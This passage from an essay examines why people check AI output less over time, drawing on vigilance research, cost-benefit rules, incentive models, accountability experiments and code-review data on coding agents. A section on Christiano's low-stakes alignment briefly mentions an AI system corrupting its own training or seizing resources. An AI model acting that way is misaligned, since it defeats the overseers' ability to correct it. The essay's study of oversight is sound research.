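The criterion may become stricter because people learn how rare signals are. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that observers at first expect too many signals, then reduce their reports to match the true rate. Similarly, a new user who has heard that AI tools make things up might look for errors everywhere, find few, and become slower to suspect one.

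This learning can go wrong when observers miss signals. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which observers judge how common signals are partly by how often they report one. Under this hypothesis, a missed signal makes signals seem rarer, so the observer becomes more cautious about reporting and misses more. Silent errors in AI text fit this pattern well, because a reader who misses one usually is not corrected and may count the document as more evidence that the tool is reliable.

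Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the prevalence effect in a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) had found a similar pattern in a vigilance task where targets made up between 2% and 36% of displays. People made more hits and more false alarms when targets were common, which is consistent with the target rate affecting their willingness to respond.

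Some of this reluctance is rational. Gawron gives the formula for the best threshold, β, which is how many times likelier an impression must be to come from an error than from a sound item before the checker should object:

β = [P(sound) / P(error)] × [(V(pass) + C(false alarm)) / (V(hit) + C(miss))]

Here P is a probability, V the value of a correct decision and C the cost of a wrong one. If one item in 50 contains an error, the first fraction is 49, so the checker should demand a lot of evidence before flagging an item, unless misses are very harmful. In the product-description example, the reviewer's threshold rises from about 1.6 to 4.5. With errors in one item in 50, the early threshold is right if a missed error is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and the later one is right if it is about 11 times as bad. Whether the reviewer has become careless or has stopped being overcautious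 depends on how much harm an error in a product description does.

The same formula complicates view two, which predicts that checking will fail on monotonous work whatever its stakes. If people object less because they have raised their criterion for objecting, higher stakes should lower it again, since the best criterion falls as the harm from a missed error grows. But during a lapse, people have stopped taking in the text, so they can't weigh the harm from an error they haven't noticed.

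*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) applies these ideas to AI in a field experiment with people who label data for AI systems. The experiment kept the true rate of targets fixed and varied how often targets appeared among the items on which labellers received feedback, to see whether this changed their decisions. The concern is that labellers who all see few targets will tend to miss the same ones, which a majority vote can't correct. However, the participants were labelling data themselves rather than checking an AI's answers.

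*EduPanel* (2026) did involve AI output. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Applying the formulas to these pooled figures gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts found errors fairly hard to distinguish from correct ratings and were also reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to 29% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that made a rating four points off, but only 29% of those that made it two points off. The study did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether the rarity of errors made the experts reluctant.

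### How far the findings apply to AI text

Errors should be easier to catch in text than on a clock, because a wrong delivery date stays on the page while a double step of the hand is over in a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains available. If that held generally, most text would be exempt from the decline, but it may not. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites evidence of a decline even when people could confirm their responses and correct mistakes. To go back over a paragraph, readers must also notice that their minds wandered the first time.

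Readers can also set their own pace, which Mackworth's observers couldn't. They can slow down over a difficult passage, but they can also skim to escape monotony. Boredom might then shorten reading times well before anyone measures a fall in catch rates.

Mackworth's observers knew they were looking only for double steps, but errors in AI text are more varied. A reader of meeting minutes may face a wrong name, an invented quotation or a missing decision. Perhaps the closest experiments are those of Adams and colleagues in the 1960s, who had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal. The National Academies report that performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but that observers missed signals throughout. If checking AI text is similar, people will be mediocre at it from the start and stay that way. The vigilance decrement would then explain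 very little of the problem, although limited attention might still explain much of it.

Timing is a more serious problem for view two. Attention can start to decline within the first few minutes of an especially demanding task, but it usually takes longer. A one-page summary takes only a minute or two to read, and the manager who forwards it unopened has spent no time on it. The silent errors that participants missed in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues can also be explained without a long spell of monotonous monitoring.

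View two is therefore strongest for work that arrives in long queues, such as hundreds of expense claims, product descriptions or data labels. Shalev similarly notes that a spelling mistake is easier to spot in a single sentence than in a long text. Attention can decline even when errors are not extremely rare. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment in which 56 people watched a stream of images for any that stayed on screen slightly longer. Detection fell over time even though these longer-lasting images made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the total.

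Some people who check AI output complain of overload rather than monotony. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes "vigilance atrophy", which comes from too little stimulation, from "verification burdens", which come from too much. A compliance officer who waves through transactions that a model has already sorted is at risk of vigilance atrophy. Verification burdens affect people who have to evaluate a lot of output they didn't write, using reasoning they can't inspect. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. He argues that the two problems call for almost opposite responses, and that one person can have both on the same day.

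The distinction is useful, but laboratory evidence suggests that the two overlap. Grier and colleagues argued that monitoring can be tedious and mentally demanding at once, so a quiet queue may tire the compliance officer too. The more practical difference may be the remedy. A smaller load would help someone with too much to verify, but it could make matters worse for someone whose mind is already wandering.

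Hallsworth's examples of vigilance atrophy include radiologists who sign off scans that an AI has already read, where a missed error could be fatal. View two predicts that they will lapse much as clerks do, but "whatever the stakes" is probably too strong, because high stakes probably weaken the effect of monotony without removing it. The radar operators and the simulated danger zone show that high stakes don't prevent a decline. But Gawron cites an experiment in which people under threat of electric shock performed better than those who weren't, and the evidence on monetary reward suggests a similar effect.

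The vigilance decrement is also too short-lived to explain why someone checks less in their third month with an AI tool than in their first. Mackworth's observers recovered in half an hour, and office workers have every night to recover. After being a subject in several such experiments, Teichner suspected that people bring less motivation to each new session, but he presented this only as introspection. A learned expectation that errors are rare is a better candidate, because it can last from one day to the next. If that is the cause, the long-term decline could occur just as easily on work that nobody finds dull.

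## View three: light checking of minor work is sensible

On the third view, most light checking of minor work is reasonable. If errors are rare and do little harm, people are right to expect few of them and may also be right to check less. Checking takes time, which is limited, so people do best to spend it where a missed error would do the most harm. The project manager who forwards a summary unread may be making a reasonable choice.

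### When a check pays for itself

The idea fits in a short rule. A check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p and d are again the chances that the output contains an error and that a check finds it, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The figures below are invented, with losses and costs in minutes of working time.

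| | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meeting summary, one reader** | 0.10 | 0.7 | 20 | 1.4 | 5 |
| **Contract clause** | 0.02 | 0.7 | 6,000 | 84 | 30 |
| **Meeting summary, 50 readers** | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 70 | 5 |

The summary is five times as likely as the clause to contain an error, but when it has one reader, checking it takes five minutes and saves 1.4 minutes on average. Checking the clause takes half an hour and saves 84 minutes on average. Checking six summaries in that half hour would save 8.4 minutes, a tenth as much.

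Tedium can enter the rule through c. If comparing a document with its source is so dull that each minute feels like two, c rises from 5 to 10 for the summary and from 30 to 60 for the clause, which is still worth checking. This makes view one look like a special case of view three, in which c depends largely on how unpleasant checking is. But if people apply the rule sensibly, tedium should change only decisions that were already close, and they should go back to checking dull work once they believe enough depends on it. The pharmacist who double-checked her tedious professional records for fear of suspension did this.

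The rule also explains the claimed decline in checking more easily than the motive does. A new user doesn't know p, so the first few checks show how far to trust the tool as well as catching errors. That extra benefit shrinks as the user learns. If p turns out to be 0.02 instead of 0.10, a check on the one-reader summary saves 0.28 minutes. Experienced users of coding agents, who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, may be adjusting in this way.

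Even wandering attention could partly be a sensible use of effort. Chebolu, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine*, treat vigilance as an internal action with benefits and drawbacks, and ask how best to control attention in a simple detection task. If this account is right, some of the lapses attributed to monotony in view two are choices of a sort, though not necessarily conscious ones.

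### Who loses, and how much

A check that isn't worthwhile for one reader can be worthwhile when the summary goes to 50 people. If an error would waste 20 minutes of each person's time, a five-minute check saves the group 70 minutes on average. But if the sender is one of the 50, the check still saves each person, including the sender, only 1.4 minutes. Judging only by their own time, all 50 can reasonably decide not to check, which leaves the group 65 minutes worse off on average than if one of them had. It would be wasteful for everyone to check, so the job falls most naturally to the sender, who has no selfish reason to do it.

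Economists also distinguish between what suits individuals and what suits the group. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who can process only a limited amount of information. These people are unprepared for an event when it is unlikely, when it calls for a different response from normal times, and when they gain from doing what others do. The paper then compares how people allocate their attention with the efficient allocation. Forwarding a summary unread is similar in some ways, since the habit works nearly every week but fails when the summary is wrong.

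The rule also depends on people estimating its inputs accurately. With one reader, the summary is worth checking once L exceeds about 71 minutes. Suppose 99 errors in 100 each lose 20 minutes, but the hundredth is a wrong delivery date that loses 6,000. The average loss is then about 80 minutes, so the manager should check. The manager is unlikely to learn this from experience, because at five errors a year the serious one occurs about once in 20 years.

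People often infer that a risk is small because they have taken it without harm. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site safely with trains still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. One safe walk is very little evidence about the chance of being hit. A manager who has checked 20 summaries and found nothing wrong has better evidence, but it may be weaker than it feels. If one summary in ten has an error and checking catches 70% of errors, a manager will still find nothing wrong in 20 summaries almost a quarter of the time.

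People can also overestimate d, the share of errors a check finds. If a tired reviewer would find only 20% of the errors in contract clauses, a check takes 30 minutes and saves only 24. A half-hearted check of an important document can therefore waste time, and it is better to check it properly or give it to someone who will.

Volume alone doesn't affect the decision. Five hundred one-reader summaries bring 500 times the losses but also 500 times the checking, so checking them all would take 2,500 minutes and save 700. Checks are worth more when errors carry over from one summary to the next. If a wrong date passes from one summary into the next four, and each wastes 20 minutes, L is 100 and the check saves seven minutes on average, slightly more than it takes. How often routine errors spread like this is an empirical question that the rule can't settle. Checks are also worth more when errors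 have a common cause. A manager who discovers that the notetaker always confuses two colleagues' names can prevent every later mistake of that kind with one check.

### What counts as too little checking

Moray and Inagaki made a related argument about automation in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they object that calling people complacent blames them for missing signals, when their behaviour may be "the fault of poor systems design". An operator with several instruments, even one who divides their attention perfectly, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to show that the operator looked at the instrument less often than an ideal operator would have.

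The same argument applies to AI output. If a manager forwards 100 summaries, each meant for one reader, without checking them, and ten contain errors, the manager's catch rate is zero. On the figures above, though, forwarding them unchecked was the right decision every time. A catch rate doesn't measure how much monitoring a system's failures warrant. Dissanayake and colleagues, for instance, counted how many silent errors programmers fixed, not how many were worth the time it would have taken to find them.

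One reply is to build the missing standard, as *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model scores how efficient each way of dividing attention is, so researchers can use it to judge a participant's monitoring. Applied to data from earlier research, it showed less efficient monitoring among participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. This suggests that at least some apparent complacency is real inefficiency, although the inefficiency could in principle come from looking too much as well as too little.

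The same model also implies that the best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. This is a problem for view three, because p × d × L shrinks whenever p does. The two standards cover different situations, and it isn't clear which is closer to reviewing AI drafts. But whether a researcher judges people complacent can depend on which standard the researcher picks.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the readings that operators looked up with all the readings they would have needed to confirm an automated diagnosis. This is easier to measure, but it treats complete verification as the standard, and defenders of view three deny that complete verification is always worth the effort.

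Others would drop the word. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, says operators weigh a lighter workload against the risk that the automation will fail. She recommends asking whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. A manager who doesn't know that AI summaries contain errors needs to be told, but one who knows and forwards them anyway may be right to, or may be leaving 49 other people to bear most of the loss.

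View three is also hard to test. If a researcher infers L and c from people's behaviour, any amount of checking will look optimal, because a skipped check is taken to show that checking wasn't worth the trouble. Testing the view requires independent estimates of the losses from errors and the effort of checking, which are difficult to get for something like a slightly wrong set of minutes.

### Low-stakes alignment

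A more ambitious case for light checking comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Much of this reasoning carries over to office work, though Christiano's aim was to isolate a manageable part of a research problem.

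If no single decision matters much, nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases. People can grade decisions as they arise and train the system on the grades. When the work changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining will eventually correct it, and by assumption the errors in the meantime do little harm. People shouldn't have to grade every decision either, since a random sample provides the same signal on average, with more noise.

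Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Compared with a system that always did what people wanted, the total shortfall should be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a given one. The argument compares the ideal history with the actual one by swapping in the actual decisions one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the losses from each swap, and these are the losses that training reduces. The square root comes from a standard result about learning from a stream of examples. Mathematicians can prove that result for convex problems, which have a simple bowl-like shape, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice.

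Suppose the worst possible summary wastes 20 minutes and the delay is 50 summaries, so that ρk is 1,000 minutes. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a total loss of 100,000 minutes for 10,000 summaries, or ten minutes each, and a million minutes for a million summaries, or one minute each. The total loss grows more slowly than the number of summaries.

This only works if people can retrain the system before serious harm builds up, and if the system can't corrupt its own training or seize resources in the meantime. People also need a good standard for grading the output, which Christiano considers the main difficulty. Without one, low stakes offer little protection. Christiano imagines a world where any big change takes thousands of small steps, but things still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

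The manager who forwards summaries unread doesn't meet these conditions, because the manager isn't grading anything. The notetaker will go on making errors unless someone reports them or the developer grades similar summaries elsewhere. The light checking that Christiano's argument supports is still organised, so that each error found is fed back to the system.

The sampled checks might also be careless. If graders miss errors at random, correct output still gets better grades than incorrect output, so training still improves the system, only more slowly. It is worse if they miss some kinds of error more often than others, as Beck and colleagues' annotators did. Suppose a system makes 50 simple slips and 50 errors that break the grading rules, graders catch 82% of the first kind and 31% of the second, and retraining removes those same shares. About 9 slips and 35 rule errors remain. With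 the same effort, the graders would now catch about 42% of the errors instead of 57%. They would also encounter far fewer errors, and might well check less carefully as a result.

If graders always approve a certain kind of error, more retraining won't remove it, and the total loss from it will grow in proportion to T rather than √T. Low stakes can therefore justify checking only a small sample, but that sample still needs careful checking.

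### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reflects a version of view three, because its human-oversight duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

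The duty is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which often fall on people other than the one doing the checking. The Act therefore deals with the problem of the 50 readers only where the possible harm is serious, and it leaves the checking of a meeting summary to the sender.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing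 that its research service has since updated, gives the late arrival of technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

Some clerical work will fall outside the duty even in sensitive fields. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", prepare for an assessment or improve work that a person has already finished, but never systems that profile people. Freshfields, a law firm, lists turning unstructured data into structured data and classifying documents among the narrow procedural tasks. These tasks are tedious, and the law treats their narrowness as a sign that little is at stake. That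 is often true, but if software that copies applicants' qualifications into a table leaves out a degree, someone may lose an interview. The provider initially judges whether its system is exempt, and must document that judgement before putting the system on the market.

Even where the duty applies, Article 14 is mainly about making careful oversight possible. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A reviewer who must approve 200 files by five o'clock may understand automation bias and still have no time to look for errors.

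## View four: reliability, workload and accountability matter more than tedium

On the fourth view, people stop checking when a system is usually right, they have other things to do, and nobody will ask whether they checked. A reviewer with 200 files to approve by five o'clock would have just as little time to check them if they were fascinating. Dull work often meets all three conditions, but so does plenty of important work, and the view implies that people are just as likely to stop checking the important work.

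Views three and four both expect people to check less as AI systems improve, but they disagree about how stakes affect checking. On view three, people weigh the effort of a check against the loss it prevents, so a large enough loss should make them check again. On view four, it does so only if the loss falls on the person who would do the checking, and often it falls on a customer or another department instead.

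### Reliable automation and competing tasks

The best-known evidence comes from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

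After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This counts against view two, because monitoring alone is surely more monotonous than monitoring while flying, yet people did it better.

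The experiment is weaker evidence about reliability than it may seem, because it mainly compared steady with changing reliability, not good with bad automation. Some people in the constant condition had automation that was constantly poor. Perhaps people decide early on how closely to watch a system and reconsider only when its behaviour changes. If so, users could stop checking a notetaker that gets a few names wrong every week as readily as one that almost never errs.

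Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review supports the idea that competing tasks contribute to complacency, and it found that experts become complacent too. An expert recognizes faults better than a novice, but that doesn't help while they are looking at something else. If the same holds for AI output, giving important work to senior people won't protect it when those people are also the busiest.

The project manager with six other things due that afternoon is in a similar position, except that participants in the simulation had to catch a malfunction as it happened, while a meeting summary can wait until tomorrow. A busy afternoon is a good reason to read the summary late, but it explains sending it unread only if colleagues need it at once or the manager is that busy every afternoon.

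### When better AI reduces effort

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua provided early evidence that better AI can make professionals try less hard. He asked 181 recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, using data from an international test of adult skills. According to a summary by Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Going through 44 applications may well be tedious, but every group did the same job, so tedium alone can't explain why the groups differed.

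In a later fact-checking experiment, described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they gave the AI's predictions too little weight rather than too much, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases this way.

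A fall in effort is therefore not always a loss. If people relax on the cases where the AI is confident and right, they are saving effort sensibly, much as in view three. The risks are that the AI makes confident errors and that people misjudge how good it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the second risk. In the model, workers choose their effort based on what they believe the AI can do, so whether a more capable AI improves the joint result depends partly on those beliefs.

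### The price of a check

Two Wharton professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described an economic version of the problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). An employer wants a worker to check an AI system's output but can't see how carefully the worker checks, so the employer has to reward results.

Suppose a worker values the effort of each check at $1, and checking finds 70% of errors. If 5% of items are wrong, 3.5% of checks find an error, so each error found must be worth about $29 to the worker for checking to break even. If 0.1% of items are wrong, each error found must be worth about $1,430.

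The employer would rarely pay these rewards, so in both cases they average $1 per item checked. But an employer who sees only the finished item can't tell whether the worker corrected it or the AI got it right. To make the same check worthwhile, that employer has to pay the $29 or $1,430 for every correct item, and almost all items are correct. The table shows the results if each error that gets through costs the employer $10,000.

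| Items that are wrong | Average saving from checking an item | Average bonus per item, if the employer rewards every correct one |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | $350 | $28 |
| **1%** | $70 | $142 |
| **0.1%** | $7 | $1,428 |

In the last row, a check still saves $7 for each dollar of effort, but no sensible employer would pay $1,428 to get it. The employer gives up a worthwhile check because the AI has improved, even though a single error costs $10,000, and this happens whether or not the work is dull.

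Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result by letting the worker choose how much effort, e, to put in. If the employer pays R for each correct item, the worker tries harder until

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

p is the AI's error rate, q(e) is the chance that a worker putting in effort e corrects an error, and c(e) is the burden of that effort. The primes denote the rates at which q and c rise with effort. The employer must double R to keep effort the same when p halves. Checking a random sample of the work doesn't help, because errors are just as rare in the sample.

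More elaborate payment rules may reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still grows without limit as the error rate, p, falls under any rule based only on accuracy, including rules that reward workers for agreeing with each other. But for workers who are indifferent to risk, the proof's lower bound on pay grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, this bound rises by a factor of about 2.3, while the simple bonus rises by a factor of 50. Planting errors avoids the problem because the worker's chance of earning a bonus then depends on how many errors the employer plants.

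*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, says employers might rationally delay adopting better AI, go without checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Oversight takes less work when an AI system fails predictably. If a notetaker is always right about dates but often wrong about names, a reader can check only the names.

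The model leaves out much of real working life. Its workers care only about money and effort, and they know the AI's error rate. Many people check because they take pride in their work, although professional norms are probably not enough when the AI rarely fails, according to the Wharton article. Yin and colleagues' version also rules out fines, because payments can't be negative. Few offices fine people for errors, but the prospect of losing a job or a reputation has much the same effect and costs the employer little as long as people check.

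The experimental evidence that bonuses restore checking is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered their annotators a bonus, but it made no meaningful difference. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports better results with bonuses that depended on how confident the AI was. Without suitable incentives, people accepted the AI's recommendations by default, even when their own judgement would have been better. The bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. Some people also relied on the AI less when it was clearly better than they were.

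### Having to answer for the result

People may also check more carefully if they might have to justify what they approved. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people they had made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) tested the idea on AI-written text in six experiments with 1,370 participants, most of whom played a role online. In the first, they worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and another offered free shipping on all orders when the offer covered only those above $50. Le and Kunz told half the participants to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the rest that basic verification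 was enough and that no manager would look.

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, by 0.14 to 0.32 points for each point lower they rated their accountability. The link was not strong. In the first experiment, felt accountability and prior experience with AI together explained 7% of the variation in complacency. Each extra point of complacency went with 75% higher odds of accepting the post about opening hours and 60% higher odds of accepting the one about shipping.

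The experiments are less convincing about whether accountability reduces errors. The instructions changed more than accountability, since one group was told that basic verification was enough, which might reasonably lead people to check less. The analysis also relies on how accountable people felt, not on the instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and be less complacent whatever their instructions.

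The link between feeling less accountable and accepting a wrong output was also inconsistent. Le and Kunz split this link into a part that ran through complacency and a part that didn't, and the second part was never statistically significant. Adding the two parts gives a rough total for each of the four wrong outputs in the first three experiments. For each one-point drop in how accountable people felt, the odds of accepting the error were about a fifth higher for two of the outputs, almost unchanged for a third, and about an eighth lower for the post about shipping.

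In one of those experiments, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback. The summary included praise no customer had given. More than a quarter of the workers had over ten years' experience in retail, but experience made no significant difference to complacency. This fits the earlier finding that experts can be complacent too.

The later experiments are more useful for view four because they varied the working conditions:

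- **Workload.** Participants processed a customer's refund request, and the AI's report left out that a charger was missing. Some read long instructions or heard that they had other urgent tasks. Neither condition raised complacency by itself. Low accountability had a clear effect only when the instructions were long and the participant was busy, with a coefficient of 0.37.
- **Shared work.** Participants scheduled appointments at a clinic. Complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI's output only when their work was closely tied to a team's. Le and Kunz had told this group that errors could disrupt the whole team, and told the others that errors would matter little. Higher stakes therefore didn't prevent the neglect, perhaps because people expected a colleague to notice.
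- **Standard of judgement.** Participants handled a warranty claim. Complacent people were more inclined to accept incorrect output if their employer judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on the result. A rule that someone must sign off every document may therefore achieve little, since a signature satisfies the rule whether or not the person has read anything.

Le and Kunz's results make it plausible that accountability and workload matter together. But Le and Kunz did not vary how tedious the work was, so their results can't show that these factors matter more than tedium.

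### Volume and polish in code review

Programmers who write about AI often blame workload as well. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in them, and built those claims into a diagram of causes and effects. The diagram shows what practitioners believe, and the researchers call it a proposed theory that others have yet to test. They also warn that their sample over-represents enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and that AI may have written some of the sources.

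The most common explanation is that AI agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers look less closely at each change. One writer describes an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a sprint (a short, fixed period of work) as "skimming, not reading". Others say the load makes them less willing to review well. Some also believe that clear responsibility helps, and that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

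Practitioners also blame polish. Reviewers approve tidy, conventional code faster because it looks as if a competent person wrote it. Polish differs from reliability because it may hide errors without reducing them. A reviewer learns something about the system from a hundred correct changes, but very little from sensible variable names. Polish could mislead people just as easily about an interesting design as about a routine update.

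Tedium still has a place in these opinions. Many developers enjoy writing code and dislike reviewing it, so an agent that writes the code leaves them with the part of the job they like least. One practitioner reports feeling more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing their own for twice as long. If heavy workloads reduce checking partly by making it miserable, workload and tedium are parts of the same explanation.

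### Whether tedium is needed

AI systems usually do routine work well, it tends to arrive in bulk, and people are rarely held accountable for checking things like meeting minutes. Reliability also makes errors rare, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare (the prevalence effect). Together, these causes could explain why people neglect tedious work even if tedium itself has no effect.

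Suppose people check 30% of AI output when the system is reliable, they are busy and nobody asks whether they checked, and 80% otherwise. Those rates are the same for dull and interesting work. If 80% of dull tasks but only 30% of interesting ones meet all three conditions, people will check 40% of the dull output and 65% of the interesting output. A researcher who compared only those two overall rates would find a gap of 25 percentage points and could easily attribute it to boredom.

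The same causes can explain why checking declines over time, since people learn that a tool is reliable and their workload grows as the tool produces more. This would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that code reviewers approve more and comment less as they continue to review agents' work. Most of the reasons people gave Lee and colleagues for not thinking critically also fit this view, although one of them, that the task was trivial, fits view three better.

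Cases where tedium and accountability should have opposite effects on checking are more informative. Views three and four both predict the behavior of the pharmacist who double-checked her tedious records. A case mentioned by Le and Kunz is harder for view four to explain. A judge fined two lawyers for submitting court citations that an AI had made up, even though lawyers answer to a judge for what they file and the AI was clearly unreliable at this task. View four can still explain the lapse if the lawyers were too busy or believed the AI was reliable. But anyone can offer these explanations after a lapse, so a fair test would have to measure people's trust in the system before the error comes to light.

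Important work is probably less exposed to lapses in checking than tedious, low-stakes work. Organisations usually ask more questions about a contract than about meeting minutes, and that accountability should protect at least some important work. The risk is greatest where errors are serious but rare, and where they surface long after anyone remembers who approved the document.

Tedium could also weaken accountability. The manager's boss may never ask about the minutes because the boss doesn't want to read them either. A study that compared dull and interesting tasks at the same level of accountability would then miss this part of tedium's effect.

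## Code review: is checking thinnest on dull, minor changes?

Code review leaves more records of people checking AI output than almost any other kind of work. A developer or an AI agent opens a pull request with a description and the lines to add or remove. Automated tests usually run on the change, and reviewers can comment on particular lines, approve it or ask for revisions. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then merges the change or closes the request. In many projects, a maintainer can merge a change that nobody has reviewed.

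Much of the research uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers often study a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The data end on 1 August 2025. Coding agents have become far stronger since then, so reviewers today may face fewer errors per change, or errors that are harder to spot.

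### Changes with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 changes. Only other AI agents reviewed another 22.7%, and people helped review the remaining 15.9%.

This is weak evidence of widespread neglect without a comparison with human-written changes. In projects where the dataset has both kinds, 71.1% of the agents' changes had a review, against 65.5% of people's. AI agents also wrote many of those reviews. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of people's, so recorded human review was about equally common for both.

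The overall figure is so high because of the other projects, where about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review. Some of those projects may rarely review anything. In others, the developer who asked the agent for the change may be the only person available to review it.

The 61.4% figure is the share of agents' changes with no recorded review by anyone, human or AI. The share with no recorded human review is 84%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) mistakenly cites 61.4% as the share without recorded human review.

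People can take part equally in reviewing agents' and humans' changes without checking them equally closely. In the projects with changes from both agents and people, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on people's changes. Excluding these and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change. The remaining comments still include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). But people may read a change carefully before instructing an agent, and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in checking.

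Someone may have checked a change even if no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues counted silently approved changes as unreviewed, and the developer who commissioned a change may have read the code before opening the pull request.

Many changes are merged so quickly that they may have had little checking. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged agent changes in the dataset were merged within six minutes of the pull request opening, as were 80% of those without a review or comment. But six minutes is enough to read a ten-line change properly, and some merges are automatic, though the records don't show which.

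### Documentation, tests, features and fixes

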